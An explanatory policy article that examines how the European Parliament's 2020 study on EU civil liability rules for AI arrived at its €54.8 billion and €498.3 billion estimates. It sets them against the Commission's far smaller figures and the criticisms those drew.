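# The European Parliament study that projected a €54.8 billion gain from EU AI liability rules by 2030

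## The study and the legal problem it addressed

Tatjana Evas estimated in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) that common EU rules on who pays when artificial intelligence causes harm could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030. That gain would come from more research and development in AI. Including broader effects, such as fewer accidents, raised the estimate to about €498.3 billion. Evas called the figures preliminary. She wrote the 232-page study for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department, which released it on 25 September 2020.

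The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets it ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. It does so through a legislative initiative report. The Committee on Legal Affairs started one on AI liability, and its rapporteur, Axel Voss, presented the first text, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (2020), on 4 May 2020. Evas wrote her study to accompany the committee's report. The committee already had a text of the law it wanted when EPRS published the study's estimate of what such a law would be worth, nearly five months after the draft.

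The study is a "European added value assessment", an estimate of what EU-level action would bring beyond what member states could achieve separately. EPRS also publishes "cost of non-Europe" studies, which estimate the benefit forgone because the EU has not acted in common. The two types are closely related, since the gain from acting is also the loss from not acting. Evas built on her own added value assessment of liability rules for autonomous vehicles (Evas, 2018) and on *Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Martens and Garrez, 2019), which the law firm DLA Piper and the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics prepared for EPRS. Such studies are background material for members and staff and do not state Parliament's official position; a notice in the 2019 study makes its authors solely responsible for the content. The studies' starting question is also slanted, because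 it concerns what common action could gain.

### What an injured person has to prove

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. It is separate from criminal punishment and regulatory fines, which do not compensate the victim. The AI debate mostly concerns harm outside any contract, as when a machine hits a passer-by. In 2020 a person harmed this way in the EU had up to three routes to compensation and could try several at once. Two of them, fault-based liability and strict liability, came from national law. The third was the Product Liability Directive of 1985, an EU law covering harm from defective products.

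The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied a later proposal on AI liability, illustrates the differences with a case. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city's pedestrian streets, and one employee supervises them from a control centre. A robot drives into a colourful baby stroller standing in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. The collision slightly injures the baby and damages the stroller, and the father, who sees it happen, suffers psychological trauma.

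| Route to compensation | Who may have to pay | What the family must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability (national law) | Anyone who acted wrongly, such as the cleaning company, a software supplier or a hacker | The damage, someone's wrongful act or omission, and a causal link between the two |
| Strict liability (national law) | The owner or operator of a technology within the scope of the rule | That the risk in question came about and caused the harm |
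| Product Liability Directive (1985) | The manufacturer or importer and, in some cases, the seller | The damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two |

Fault is the hardest of these to establish. The Commission listed seven possible causes of the collision, and different parties would be at fault depending on the cause. The vision software may have classified the stroller as part of the banner. Its supplier may have had a fix and failed to send it out, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The supervisor may not have been paying attention. Someone may have jammed the sensors. Or the developers, trying to reduce false alarms, may have released an update that raised the confidence level the software needed to count something as an obstacle, which caused it to discard the stroller.

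An expert might find from the robot's logs that the stroller was missing from the list of detected objects, and intact sensor data would count against jamming. But the robot's route planning and motor control also run on complex AI models, and even an expert may be unable to trace the collision to one input, let alone to one person's mistake. If the court requires the family to exclude the other explanations, the family loses. The attempt is also expensive. An economic study for the Commission estimated that minimum lawyers' fees in Austria would be about €6,500 higher in an AI case than in an ordinary one, and maximum fees about €58,000 higher.

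Under strict liability, the family would only have to show that the robot was involved in the accident and caused the injury, not that anyone made a mistake. Victims of car crashes have the same burden where strict liability applies to vehicles. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should bear its costs. But the family could use strict liability only if a rule covered cleaning robots. Many national rules apply it to particular technologies, such as motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants, while some cover dangerous activities or the use of objects more generally. Whether the same robot is covered could therefore differ between neighbouring countries.

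The Product Liability Directive also spares the family from proving fault. They must show that the robot lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. A robot that drives into a stationary stroller makes that part easy. The directive's limits are elsewhere:

- It covers personal injury, and damage to consumer property only above €500. The stroller would probably fall below that threshold, and the father's trauma is outside the directive altogether.
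- It gives no claim against the cleaning company, which did not produce the robot.
- The manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market. A faulty update is exactly such a case.
- If the family turns to the firm that wrote the vision software, that firm can reply that software is not a "product" under the directive, and that it is therefore not a producer.

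Most of the difficulty with fault comes from AI's autonomy and opacity. An autonomous system makes decisions that no person determined in advance, and these come between the human act and the harm. When a system is opaque, nobody can readily explain how it reached its decision. The old rules work tolerably well where neither property is a factor. The Commission sees no special problem of proof with simple software that executes fixed instructions, or with a diagnostic tool whose suggestions a doctor may accept or reject, since the doctor's decision is a human act that a court can judge.

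The Commission developed the robot case with its own Joint Research Centre. Researchers at that centre, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), also concluded in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, from an analysis of use cases, that the law should ease the victim's burden of proof. Because the centre is part of the Commission, this agreement should count for less than agreement between separate institutions.

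### Evas's comparison of national rules

Evas had three aims, according to the study's introduction, which Civile.it reproduced in its *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020). The first was to explain what liability rules do for society and the economy, and why they should therefore be central to AI policy. The second was to examine how existing EU and national law applied to AI. The third was to measure the value of common action, first the gain from additional research and development and then the broader effects.

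The study's account of what liability rules do draws on existing literature. *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021) sets out the economic reasoning. A duty to pay for harm gives producers, operators and users a reason to take care, and the duty should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. As machines become more autonomous, control over them shifts from their owners and users to the companies that make them, which is an argument for shifting some of the liability to those companies. Some should stay with operators, who still choose where to run a system and whether to keep it updated.

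Evas also concluded, in a passage the European Commission later cited, that uncertain and fragmented liability rules can discourage innovation, slow the spread of AI, and raise costs for consumers. Her economic estimate depends on this conclusion. If companies hold back because they cannot predict their liability, clearer rules could lead to research that would otherwise not happen.

For the national comparison, she collected a new dataset of the rules in 19 member states and mapped how each combined fault-based and strict liability, and under what conditions strict liability applied. She did this partly because an EU rule would have to fit into existing national rules. She found "great divergence" both in the rules and in how flexibly they could adjust to AI, as Maéva EB. reported in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*. Hardly any member state had yet legislated specifically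 on AI liability, and the exceptions concerned drones, autonomous vehicles and medical applications.

Another chapter covers policy options. Martens and Garrez had laid out four the year before: leave the law unchanged, widen the Product Liability Directive, give AI systems their own legal personality ("electronic personhood"), or write a new EU framework that builds on existing law. In its opening analysis of their study, EPRS found no suitable legal basis for electronic personhood. It judged that widening the directive would be legally easier but would tie the new rules to the directive's existing provisions. It preferred the new framework, which it considered harder to enact but better tailored to the technology. Evas also called for a "clear and coherent" EU regime.

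### Why EU rules rather than national ones

The argument for common EU rules depends on the differences between national laws, because any member state could lighten the burden of proof in its own courts without EU action. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs a claim, so a company that runs identical robots in ten member states has to assess its liability under ten sets of rules. No member state can remove that cost by changing its own law alone.

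Evas thought it very likely that, without common action, national practice would diverge further and in some situations obstruct the internal market. Acting early would reduce that risk, as few countries yet had their own rules to give up. There was some evidence that national rules were coming, since the European Commission found that AI strategies in Italy, Malta, the Czech Republic, Poland and Portugal mentioned initiatives to clarify liability. Divergence also matters to victims. In a letter reported by Euronews (2025), civil society groups objected that a person's chances of compensation would depend on the member state where the harm happened.

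The Commission's staff acknowledged a weakness in this argument. National liability laws also differ for ordinary goods such as lawnmowers, yet trade in those goods continues. The staff answered that AI was important enough to the economy to justify special treatment, that national AI laws would make the existing differences worse, and that an attempt to harmonise liability law in general would fail. Only the second claim identifies a legal problem specific to AI, and it is a prediction about what national parliaments would do.

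### Could the courts have adapted existing law?

Judges can apply general concepts such as negligence, causation and defect to machines that the legislature never had in mind. On this view, a new EU regime was premature because existing law needed time and court cases to develop, perhaps with some amendments to the directive. In a few member states, courts already presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and its cause, and other national rules shift the burden of proof in particular situations.

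In the Commission's public consultation, 44 of 85 business respondents disagreed that it was unclear how national liability rules would apply to AI, while 27 agreed. This is not surprising, since businesses are often the defendants in these cases. Even so, 35 of the 85 agreed that victims could find it difficult to prove their case when an AI system is opaque and complex, and only 24 disagreed.

Buiten and colleagues made the fullest case against a general EU regime, in a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe that had financial support from Google and Vodafone. They argued that different national rules let countries experiment and learn from one another, whereas a common regime would disturb the internal coherence of each country's law. They also doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between "autonomous" systems and ordinary ones, or list "high-risk" applications without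 considering the setting in which people use them. They favoured limiting further harmonisation to sectors that already had EU safety rules.

Even so, they did not want to leave everything to judges. They recommended that the EU state plainly that software is a product and suggested that it might need to lower the standard of proof for defects and causation. They therefore disagree with Evas mainly about the liability of operators, such as the cleaning company, and about whether one set of rules should cover AI in every sector.

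The Commission argued against waiting for the courts because a judgment settles one dispute and in most cases does not bind other courts. Even within the same country, judges might disagree about whether to ease the burden of proof for the family with the stroller. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that neither national law nor the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 could satisfactorily settle who is liable for a discriminatory hiring tool or a generative model's defamatory output.

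In 2022 the Commission still knew of no court case in which the difficulties it described had arisen, because most of the AI systems in question were not yet on the market. The Commission and its critics therefore could not point to cases showing whether courts would handle these difficulties or leave victims uncompensated.

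## How the €54.8 billion figure was produced

Evas estimated the value of common liability rules in two steps. She first estimated the net benefit of additional investment in AI research and development (R&D), which gave the €54.8 billion figure, and then added the broader effects. In the methods section that Civile.it reproduced, she wrote that she had built on the data, methodology and results of the 2019 study by Martens and Garrez, which had already modelled the effect of harmonised liability rules on R&D.

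In their main result, Martens and Garrez estimated that EU GDP in 2030 would be 0.04% higher with harmonised rules than without them. Explaining the €54.8 billion therefore means explaining how the modellers arrived at 0.04% and how a gain of that size could become €54.8 billion.

### The E3ME model

Cambridge Econometrics carried out the economic part of the 2019 study with E3ME, its own macroeconomic model. The firm originally developed E3ME through the European Commission's research programmes, and the Commission has used it for impact assessments of laws on energy efficiency and work-life balance. The model divides the economy into 69 sectors. Its 33 sets of equations cover quantities such as consumption, investment, trade, prices and employment, and are estimated from economic data for each country and sector.

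In E3ME, demand determines output unless the economy runs short of labour or other capacity. If foreign customers buy more European medical robots, the manufacturer buys more parts from its suppliers and hires more workers. The workers spend their wages, which raises demand in other sectors, and firms that expect to sell more invest in new capacity. Some of the extra demand goes to imports rather than EU producers. When people lose their jobs, these effects work in reverse. A worker replaced by a machine can stay unemployed and spend less in E3ME, whereas many economic models assume full employment, so that displaced workers soon find other work. The possibility of lasting unemployment greatly affects the results.

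The cost of non-Europe is the difference in 2030 GDP between two runs of the E3ME model. In the baseline run, the differing national rules stay in place. In the other, the EU adopts a specific framework for robotics and AI, which could build on the Product Liability Directive. E3ME does not represent liability law or a company's uncertainty about who will sue it, so the modellers had to decide themselves how much the new framework would change R&D, employment and costs, and enter those changes. E3ME then calculated the effects on the rest of the economy.

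### What the modellers assumed

The study covered AI and robotics in four markets: transport and logistics, household products, hobbies and entertainment, and medicine. It left out self-driving vehicles. In each market, the modellers separated the industries that produce the technology, such as manufacturers of medical instruments, from those that use it, such as hospitals. E3ME's sectors are broader than these markets, so the modellers scaled each change down to the share of the sector that the new rules would affect.

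Their central assumption was that harmonisation would bring everything forward by one year. Levels of research and adoption that the EU would otherwise have reached in 2031 would arrive in 2030. They turned this into specific inputs:

| Input | Assumed change from the baseline | Basis | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business R&D by technology producers | 10% higher | Modellers' assumption | All three scenarios |
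| Jobs in industries that use the technology | 2.8% fewer in transport, 1.9% in health and care, 2.5% in entertainment | Forecasts by the consultancy PwC | Both adoption scenarios |
| Productive capacity of those industries | Higher, by an amount that varies with sector and region | PwC estimates | Both adoption scenarios |
| Insurance cover that producers buy | 20%, 10% or 0% more, depending on the country | Modellers' assumption | Both adoption scenarios |
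| Investment by users | €100,000 for each additional job replaced | Modellers' assumption | One adoption scenario |

The R&D assumption takes two forms, a one-year acceleration and a 10% increase in spending. These are equivalent only if spending on AI research in these industries would have grown by about 10% a year anyway.

The additional job losses in the table are also roughly one year's share of a longer forecast. PwC had forecast that automation would eliminate 25% of jobs in transport and storage by 2030, 17% in health and social work, and 22% in arts and entertainment. The losses in the table are about a ninth of those figures.

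For insurance, Martens and Garrez sorted the member states by how well their existing law protected consumers. Producers in countries with basic protection, such as Denmark, Ireland and Bulgaria, would need 20% more cover under the new regime. Those in a middle group that included Belgium, Poland and Sweden would need 10% more. Producers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland would need no extra cover because protection there was already high. The grouping was an assumption, and it limited the total cost because it exempted the EU's largest economies.

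The scenarios also exclude any gain from additional foreign investment. The modellers expected clearer rules to attract such investment, but found no clear evidence of how much.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Cambridge Econometrics ran the model for the EU without the United Kingdom. These are the differences from the baseline in 2030:

| Scenario | GDP | Employment | Net trade with countries outside the EU |
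|---|---|---|---|
| More R&D only | +0.04% | +0.01% | +0.45% |
| More R&D and faster adoption, without extra investment | −0.11% | −0.37% | +0.91% |
| More R&D and faster adoption, with extra investment | +0.03% | −0.23% | +0.77% |

In the R&D-only scenario, European producers make better products. They export more and take some of the home market from imports, and the additional sales create jobs. Every effect is favourable because the modellers entered only a single, favourable change. The scenario includes no additional insurance costs or job losses from automation, and it assumes that European companies adopt AI no faster than they would have under the old rules.

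The second scenario adds faster adoption, and GDP falls. The additional automation removes about 724,000 jobs across the EU, including 416,000 in health and residential care. Those workers then spend less, which leads to further job losses elsewhere. Employers save on wages, but if they keep prices unchanged, the savings become profits, only some of which are reinvested. The machines also increase the amount that companies could produce, but much of that capacity may go unused for lack of customers. Trade improves, but partly because people who spend less also buy fewer imports.

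In the third scenario, companies have to buy new equipment and software to replace workers. Replacing 724,000 jobs at €100,000 each would require about €72 billion of investment, part of which goes to suppliers outside the EU. This spending turns the fall in GDP into a small gain, but employment remains 0.23% below the baseline. Martens and Garrez noted that companies might instead pay for the equipment and software by putting up fewer buildings, but they did not model this. That would help the EU economy less, because construction relies more on local suppliers.

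A reasonable argument for leaving the job losses out of an estimate about liability law is that companies will automate under any liability regime, and the new rules would only bring the losses forward. Displaced workers may also find other jobs. PwC expected AI to displace about seven million jobs in the UK by 2037 and create 7.2 million. Martens and Garrez put PwC's forecasts of job losses into the model but added no comparable forecast of new jobs, so the −0.11% may be too pessimistic.

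The insurance costs are harder to exclude, because Martens and Garrez attributed them to the new regime itself. A stricter law would lead producers to buy more cover. The R&D-only scenario also assumes no faster adoption, which is inconsistent with one of the main arguments for harmonisation, that common rules would make people trust AI and use it sooner.

EPRS nevertheless put the R&D-only result in the study's abstract, as a possible gain of 0.04% of GDP. Its fuller summary, published in August 2019, represented Martens and Garrez more accurately. It called the effect "highly uncertain" and described a small increase in GDP and employment from extra R&D, followed by a small decrease once the wider effects of AI were included.

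### The evidence for more R&D

The 0.04% depends entirely on the assumption that R&D spending would be 10% higher. Martens and Garrez searched the literature but reported that they had not found "any solid evidence" on which to base assumptions about R&D and investment. They also had not found a useful method for measuring the effect of harmonisation in studies of other products. Where evidence was missing, they used what they called a "pragmatic rationale".

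The modellers assumed that harmonised liability rules would increase research and calculated what the increase would be worth, so the study is not evidence that the rules would have that effect. A tax credit that raised the same companies' R&D by 10% would have produced the same 0.04% gain, before counting its cost to the taxpayer. The gain would be roughly half as large if harmonisation raised R&D by 5% instead of 10%, and zero if it had no effect on R&D.

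Martens and Garrez reported finding concrete evidence only on job losses and productivity, and it came from PwC's projections for broad sectors. The R&D-only scenario, which produced the most favourable of the three results, omits these inputs and so has the least evidence behind it.

Their review of earlier EU regulation did not clearly show whether regulation helps or harms innovation. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, had mixed effects on costs and innovation, while its law on genetically modified organisms pushed research out of Europe. They concluded that a liability regime for AI might encourage companies to develop safer systems, but should not be so strict that it discouraged R&D.

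ECIPE (2023), a trade policy think tank, found in an econometric analysis that legal uncertainty significantly affects value added in the EU. This supports part of Evas's reasoning, that unclear liability holds companies back. But ECIPE used the finding to criticise the reform of the Product Liability Directive, because it expected the new rules to create other legal risks. Common rules can reduce uncertainty about which law applies and still expose companies to more claims.

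Stricter liability can also take money away from research. An earlier study for the European Commission, under a 2002 contract, examined the "development risk clause", which protects producers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. It concluded that the clause supports innovation, partly because companies do not have to move money from R&D to insurance. None of the three scenarios accounts for this effect. The R&D input is set 10% above the baseline even where producers pay for more insurance.

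### From 0.04% of GDP to €54.8 billion

In the sentence quoted in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, Evas says only that the €54.8 billion gain would come "by 2030". This could mean the gain in 2030 alone or the total for all years up to then.

The size of the EU economy offers a clue. Implement Consulting Group, in *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU*, put the EU's real GDP at about €13 trillion in 2023, measured in 2010 prices. In the prices of 2019 the figure was close to €14 trillion. On that basis:

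- A gain of 0.04% is worth €5.6 billion a year (0.0004 × €14 trillion).
- Ten such years add up to €56 billion.
- €54.8 billion in a single year would be about 0.4% of GDP, ten times the 2019 result.

The €54.8 billion figure is most likely the 2019 result added up over ten years. A gain of 0.04% a year comes to €54.8 billion over a decade if the economy is €13.7 trillion, which was about the size of the EU's when Evas wrote the study. If this explanation is right, the gain is about €5.5 billion a year, or roughly €12 for each person in the EU.

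This inference from the arithmetic is uncertain, because the 0.04% describes 2030, after a decade of higher R&D, and the effect in earlier years would probably have been smaller. If it grew steadily from nothing to 0.04% over ten years, the total would be about €31 billion. Reaching €54.8 billion with the 2019 result requires the full gain in almost every year from 2021, when the Commission had not yet proposed a law.

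Evas may also have enlarged the 2019 estimate. She considered its results partial, and extending them beyond four markets would have increased the gain. Making the effect ten times as large would be a big adjustment, but the arithmetic alone does not rule it out.

EPRS's other publications do not settle the question, because its researchers used similar wording for both kinds of figure. In the same month as the liability study, Evas (2020) completed *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, which estimated that common rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs "by 2030". The €294.9 billion appears to be the gain in a single year, because the study's table of benefits gives separate amounts for 2025 and 2030.

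A month later, Niombo Lomba and Evas estimated the value of new rules for digital services. According to CR-online's *EU Parliament Think Tank Study on Digital Services Act* (2020), they expected the rules to add at least €76 billion to GDP "between 2020 and 2030", which reads as a total for the decade. Such a total is easily confused with the level in a single year, as descriptions of a later study show. The European Parliament's *Digital transformation* page gives a cost of non-Europe of up to €1.3 trillion "by 2033", as if it were the level in that year. Ecorys, which carried out the study, described the same amount as cumulative in *The Cost of NonEurope on Digital Transformation*.

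Two other publications by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) specified the period their estimates covered. *Potential added value growth under various scenarios* (EPRS, 2020) labelled a gain of €0.5 trillion as "cumulated" over 2020 to 2035. An EPRS article (2025) expressed the benefit of joint investment in digital technology as a share of GDP in one year, 2035. Either form would have clarified whether the liability estimate was a cumulative or single-year gain.

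"Added value" is also a loose term. The European Parliament's *Europe's two trillion euro dividend* (2019) uses it for both additional GDP and savings from better use of public money. The €54.8 billion is probably all GDP, since it concerns R&D and builds on a model that measures GDP.

### Why Evas called the figure preliminary

Evas wrote that her estimates should provide "only initial guidance and discussion" on the costs and benefits of EU liability rules, because the two studies she built on gave "very partial results". They covered only certain sectors and certain kinds of effect, mainly R&D. This caveat suggests that a more complete study would find a larger gain, but when Cambridge Econometrics included more effects in the 2019 results, the gain became slightly smaller in one scenario and turned into a loss in the other.

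Martens and Garrez described their numbers as "indicative, rather than a precise estimate", meant to show which effects mattered most and how sensitive the outcome was to the assumptions. The model is informative for this purpose even without good data on R&D. It shows that the effect of automation on jobs could easily outweigh the benefit of additional research, a possibility that is not visible in the single figure of €54.8 billion.

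There were good reasons to publish a rough estimate anyway. Many of the products in question did not yet exist in 2019, so better data would have taken years to arrive, and by then member states might have passed conflicting laws. A number with stated assumptions also gave the Commission something specific to respond to. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, which Evas cited in her study of AI ethics, the Commission must give detailed reasons if it declines Parliament's request for a law, including a response to the analysis of European added value.

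A range would have served these purposes better. In an economy of €14 trillion, the three scenarios run from a loss of about €15 billion in 2030 to a gain of nearly €6 billion. Single figures are easier to quote, but people tend to leave out their caveats. When CEPS argued for harmonised AI liability rules in February 2025, it wrote that such rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. That sentence did not mention that Evas had called her estimates preliminary.

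## The €498.3 billion figure and competing estimates

Research and development makes up 11% of Evas's larger estimate. The other €443.5 billion comes from the second step of her calculation, in which, according to the methods section on Civile.it, she added the value of fewer accidents, effects on health and the environment, tax revenue, and effects on users. Since the 2019 study by Martens and Garrez dealt mainly with R&D, most of that amount probably comes from her other source, her own 2018 study of autonomous vehicles.

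### The value of earlier driverless cars

Evas (2018), in *A common EU approach to liability rules and insurance*, estimated that the EU would gain about €148 billion if people adopted autonomous vehicles five years sooner. The estimate covers earlier adoption for any reason, so the whole gain can be attributed to better liability rules only if they would speed up adoption by the full five years.

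Evas's argument that liability rules affect adoption depended largely on consumer trust. She argued that EU law did not adequately cover four risks of driverless vehicles: software failure, network failure, hacking, and programmers' choices about how a vehicle behaves. Without new rules, injured people would probably bear some of these costs themselves, confidence would fall, and adoption would slow. But Evas also judged that the existing rules on motor insurance and defective products generally worked well and could in principle cope with driverless vehicles. Such rules might delay adoption somewhat, but five years is a long delay to attribute to them.

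Evas credited most of the gain to laws that help people adopt driverless vehicles earlier, which would include rules on testing and licensing as well as liability rules. Lower litigation costs and greater consumer trust, the effects most closely tied to liability, would bring "further added value" once the vehicles were common.

For other kinds of AI, Martens and Garrez assumed that common liability rules would bring adoption forward by one year. Applying the same assumption to vehicles would reduce the €148 billion to about €30 billion, if each year of acceleration is worth the same amount.

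In the abstract of the 2018 study, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) acknowledged that measuring the added value had "proved difficult and inconclusive" at that stage of the technology. It based the case for EU action on qualitative arguments about legal certainty, lower costs for carmakers and public administrations, and consumer protection.

### From €148 billion to €498.3 billion

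Evas's introduction to the 2020 study lists the broader effects without dividing the €443.5 billion among them. That amount is almost exactly three times the vehicle result of €148 billion. Tripling €148 billion and adding the €54.8 billion for R&D gives €498.8 billion, the total that the European Commission printed twice when it cited her study. This may be a coincidence. If it is not, Evas multiplied the vehicle result, perhaps to cover other kinds of AI, and roughly 89% of her total depends on a calculation that EPRS had called inconclusive.

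The total also combines different kinds of value. Extra R&D raises GDP, while fewer deaths and cleaner air make people better off in ways GDP mostly does not count. Tax revenue is a transfer from households and companies to governments, so adding it to a gain in GDP would count the same income twice unless Evas corrected for the overlap. She did avoid overlap between the R&D and vehicle gains, because the 2019 study that estimated the R&D gain excluded self-driving vehicles.

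It is therefore misleading to express €498.3 billion as a share of EU GDP (about 3.6% in 2019 prices), since much of the sum may not be GDP.

### The Commission's estimate for 2025

In its 2022 impact assessment for the proposed AI Liability Directive, the European Commission arrived at a far smaller number. It estimated that easing the victim's burden of proof would increase the value of the EU's AI market by between €500 million and €1.1 billion. The calculation has three steps:

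1. The consultancy Deloitte, which prepared an economic study for the Commission, estimated the size of the AI market in each sector of the economy.
2. Deloitte then estimated what share of the AI applications in each sector could cause harm of a kind that the law may compensate. The shares ranged from about 22% to 42%.
3. The Commission took the value of this affected market in 2025 and assumed that the new rules would raise it by 5%.

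Working backwards, the affected market was worth about €10 billion to €22 billion.

The 5% came from Deloitte's closer study of six uses of AI: autonomous vehicles, delivery robots and drones, traffic management, warehouse robots, medical diagnosis, and robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. For these, Deloitte estimated that harmonisation would raise the value of the affected cross-border trade by 5% to 7%. The Commission called its use of the lower figure conservative, but applying an effect on cross-border trade to the whole affected market was generous, because that market includes companies that sell only at home and gain less from common rules. Deloitte's figure also assumed strict liability for some AI applications, which the Commission had decided to postpone.

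The Commission expected liability insurance premiums to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year across the EU. It described this as a 15% increase in premiums for AI-related risks, which it estimated at €10.57 million to €32.21 million. But the published costs amount to an increase of about 50%, while a 15% increase would be €1.6 million to €4.8 million. The discrepancy does not undermine the Commission's conclusion, since even the higher costs are tiny compared with the claimed benefit.

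The Commission's Joint Research Centre also modelled a single product, the robotic vacuum cleaner. It found a total gain of €30 million to €54 million, counting the benefit to buyers, sellers' profits, and compensation for injured third parties.

These estimates differ in what they measure as well as in size:

| Estimate | Amount | What it measures | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
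| Evas, AI liability rules, R&D only | €54.8 billion | Net benefit of more AI research, probably GDP | "By 2030", probably a ten-year total | Member states acting individually |
| Evas, AI liability rules, all effects | €498.3 billion | R&D plus accidents, health, environment, tax and users | "By 2030" | Member states acting individually |
| Evas, driverless vehicles | About €148 billion | Economic value of earlier adoption | Adoption brought forward by five years | Adoption at the expected pace |
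| Evas, AI ethics rules | €294.9 billion | GDP | Apparently the single year 2030 | Member states acting individually |
| European Commission, burden of proof | €0.5–1.1 billion | Value of the AI market | 2025 | No EU action, with possible changes to national law |

The €54.8 billion and the Commission's estimate may be closer than they look. If the R&D gain is a ten-year total, it is about €5.5 billion a year. The Commission's figure is for 2025, when the AI market would still be small, and Deloitte expected the affected part of that market to grow by 44% to 56% a year until then. If that growth had continued to 2030, a 5% gain would be worth roughly €3 billion to €10 billion that year. The comparison is rough, because few markets grow that fast for long and sales are not the same as GDP.

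No such adjustment reconciles the €498.3 billion figure with the European Commission's estimate, since it is between about 450 and 1,000 times as large. The Commission cited the 2020 study but called Parliament's attempt to quantify the benefits "inconclusive". It objected that Evas had not connected her numbers to a clearly defined set of policy options, so it could not easily apply them to the options it was considering. Even so, it credited her numbers with "a reasoned view on the order of magnitude" of the possible benefits. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate, which was at least two orders of magnitude smaller than the total.

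### Criticism of the Commission's numbers

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's draft impact assessments, discussed the one on AI liability on 6 April 2022. Its opinion, published as the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was "positive with reservations" and found significant shortcomings. The Board could not tell how credible or relevant the estimates were, because Deloitte had not modelled the options the Commission was proposing. It also found too little support for the claim that businesses would gain more from legal certainty than they would pay, a claim that seemed to contradict businesses' own views.

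Two other objections affect how much of any gain can be attributed to liability law. The Board wanted the baseline to reflect the proposed AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, because safer systems would cause less harm and reduce the need for liability rules. The Commission replied that it had taken this into account but could describe the effect only in words because no figures existed. The Board also asked why the Commission had not assessed Parliament's request for a complete reversal of the burden of proof, under which the defendant would have to disprove fault.

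In response, the Commission explained its choice of options more fully and acknowledged that they differed from the ones Deloitte had studied. The estimate stayed at €500 million to €1.1 billion in both the draft the Board reviewed and the published version.

EPRS published a second assessment of the proposal on 19 September 2024, at the request of Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. According to Table.Media's *AI liability* (2024), EPRS found significant shortcomings in the Commission's work. *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, reports that EPRS considered the analysis of policy options insufficient, much as the Board had two years earlier.

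EPRS used this second assessment to argue for a more ambitious law. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that EPRS wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI (models with many different uses), along with the uses that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk. EPRS also recommended strict liability and proposed turning the directive into a broader law on software liability, because separate rules for AI would leave the market fragmented and the law unclear. Developers cannot always tell whether a program counts as AI, which would matter less under a general software law. But a wider law with strict liability would also expose more companies to more claims, so the Commission's estimate for a modest change in the burden of proof cannot simply be applied to it.

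### Whether liability rules help or hinder innovation

All the positive estimates assume that better liability rules would lead companies to invest more or customers to buy more. Companies gave little support to the first assumption in the Commission's public consultation, where only 17 of 85 business respondents expected companies to defer or abandon AI investments if liability law stayed as it was. Businesses worried more about diverging national reforms, which 46 of the 85 expected to bring additional costs. The small companies among them were more favourable to EU action, possibly because they cannot afford lawyers in several countries.

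The econometric evidence concerns legal risk in general. ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* found that legal risk had the strongest effect on value added in industries that use digital technology intensively, such as software. It also identified six sources of new legal risk that, in ECIPE's view, the Commission had largely overlooked when assessing the reform of the Product Liability Directive.

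AI companies are therefore likely to be sensitive to changes in liability law, whether those changes help or hurt them. ECIPE published the study in 2023, before the EU adopted the revised directive, so it had no data on how the reform affected companies. Its conclusion that the reform would be harmful therefore relies on its legal analysis of the six risks as well as on the statistics. The Commission also started from the premise that uncertainty is costly, but concluded that its own proposal would be beneficial.

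The evidence on customers is better. In a behavioural study ordered by the European Commission, researchers surveyed more than 8,000 people to test how different liability rules affected their attitude to AI products. Participants were less willing to buy a product if they would have to prove someone's fault after it harmed them, and more willing if the law eased that burden or made another party, such as the producer, strictly liable. These were stated intentions in an experiment, and people may pay less attention to liability rules when shopping.

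The same study also found that when participants considered harm to someone else, they were more willing to buy if they were unlikely to have to pay for it. They preferred this to be because the victim could easily get compensation from another party, rather than because the victim would struggle to prove a claim. A strict rule that made the owner of a household robot pay could therefore reduce demand, while one that made the manufacturer pay could increase it.

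Liability can also change what companies develop without changing how much they spend. The Commission cited *Punishing Robots* (2020), a chapter by the economists Galasso and Luo on how liability rules may influence product design. The Commission expected companies to favour more transparent AI systems if courts could ask them to explain an accident. An estimate of total R&D spending, such as the one behind the €54.8 billion, would not include that benefit.

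Deloitte's comparison of possible EU measures gives the clearest indication that the effect could be positive or negative. The European Commission reported these results for cross-border trade in AI products and services:

- A non-binding recommendation to member states would produce no increase, because too few would follow it consistently.
- An easier burden of proof combined with strict liability for certain high-risk uses would increase trade by at least 5%.
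- Strict liability for every AI system, whatever its risk, would have a negative effect overall. Common rules would still reduce uncertainty, but the additional liability and compliance costs would cancel the benefit, and insurers might be unable to cover such a wide range of technologies.

Deloitte made these projections using surveys and interviews, before most of the products existed. They still explain why the Commission objected that Evas's figures were not tied to a particular set of rules. Rules with the same aim of harmonisation could raise or lower investment, depending on who has to pay and for which systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a later study for the same committee, recommended strict liability only for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each. That is closer to the version Deloitte projected would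 bring a gain than to the one it projected would bring a loss.

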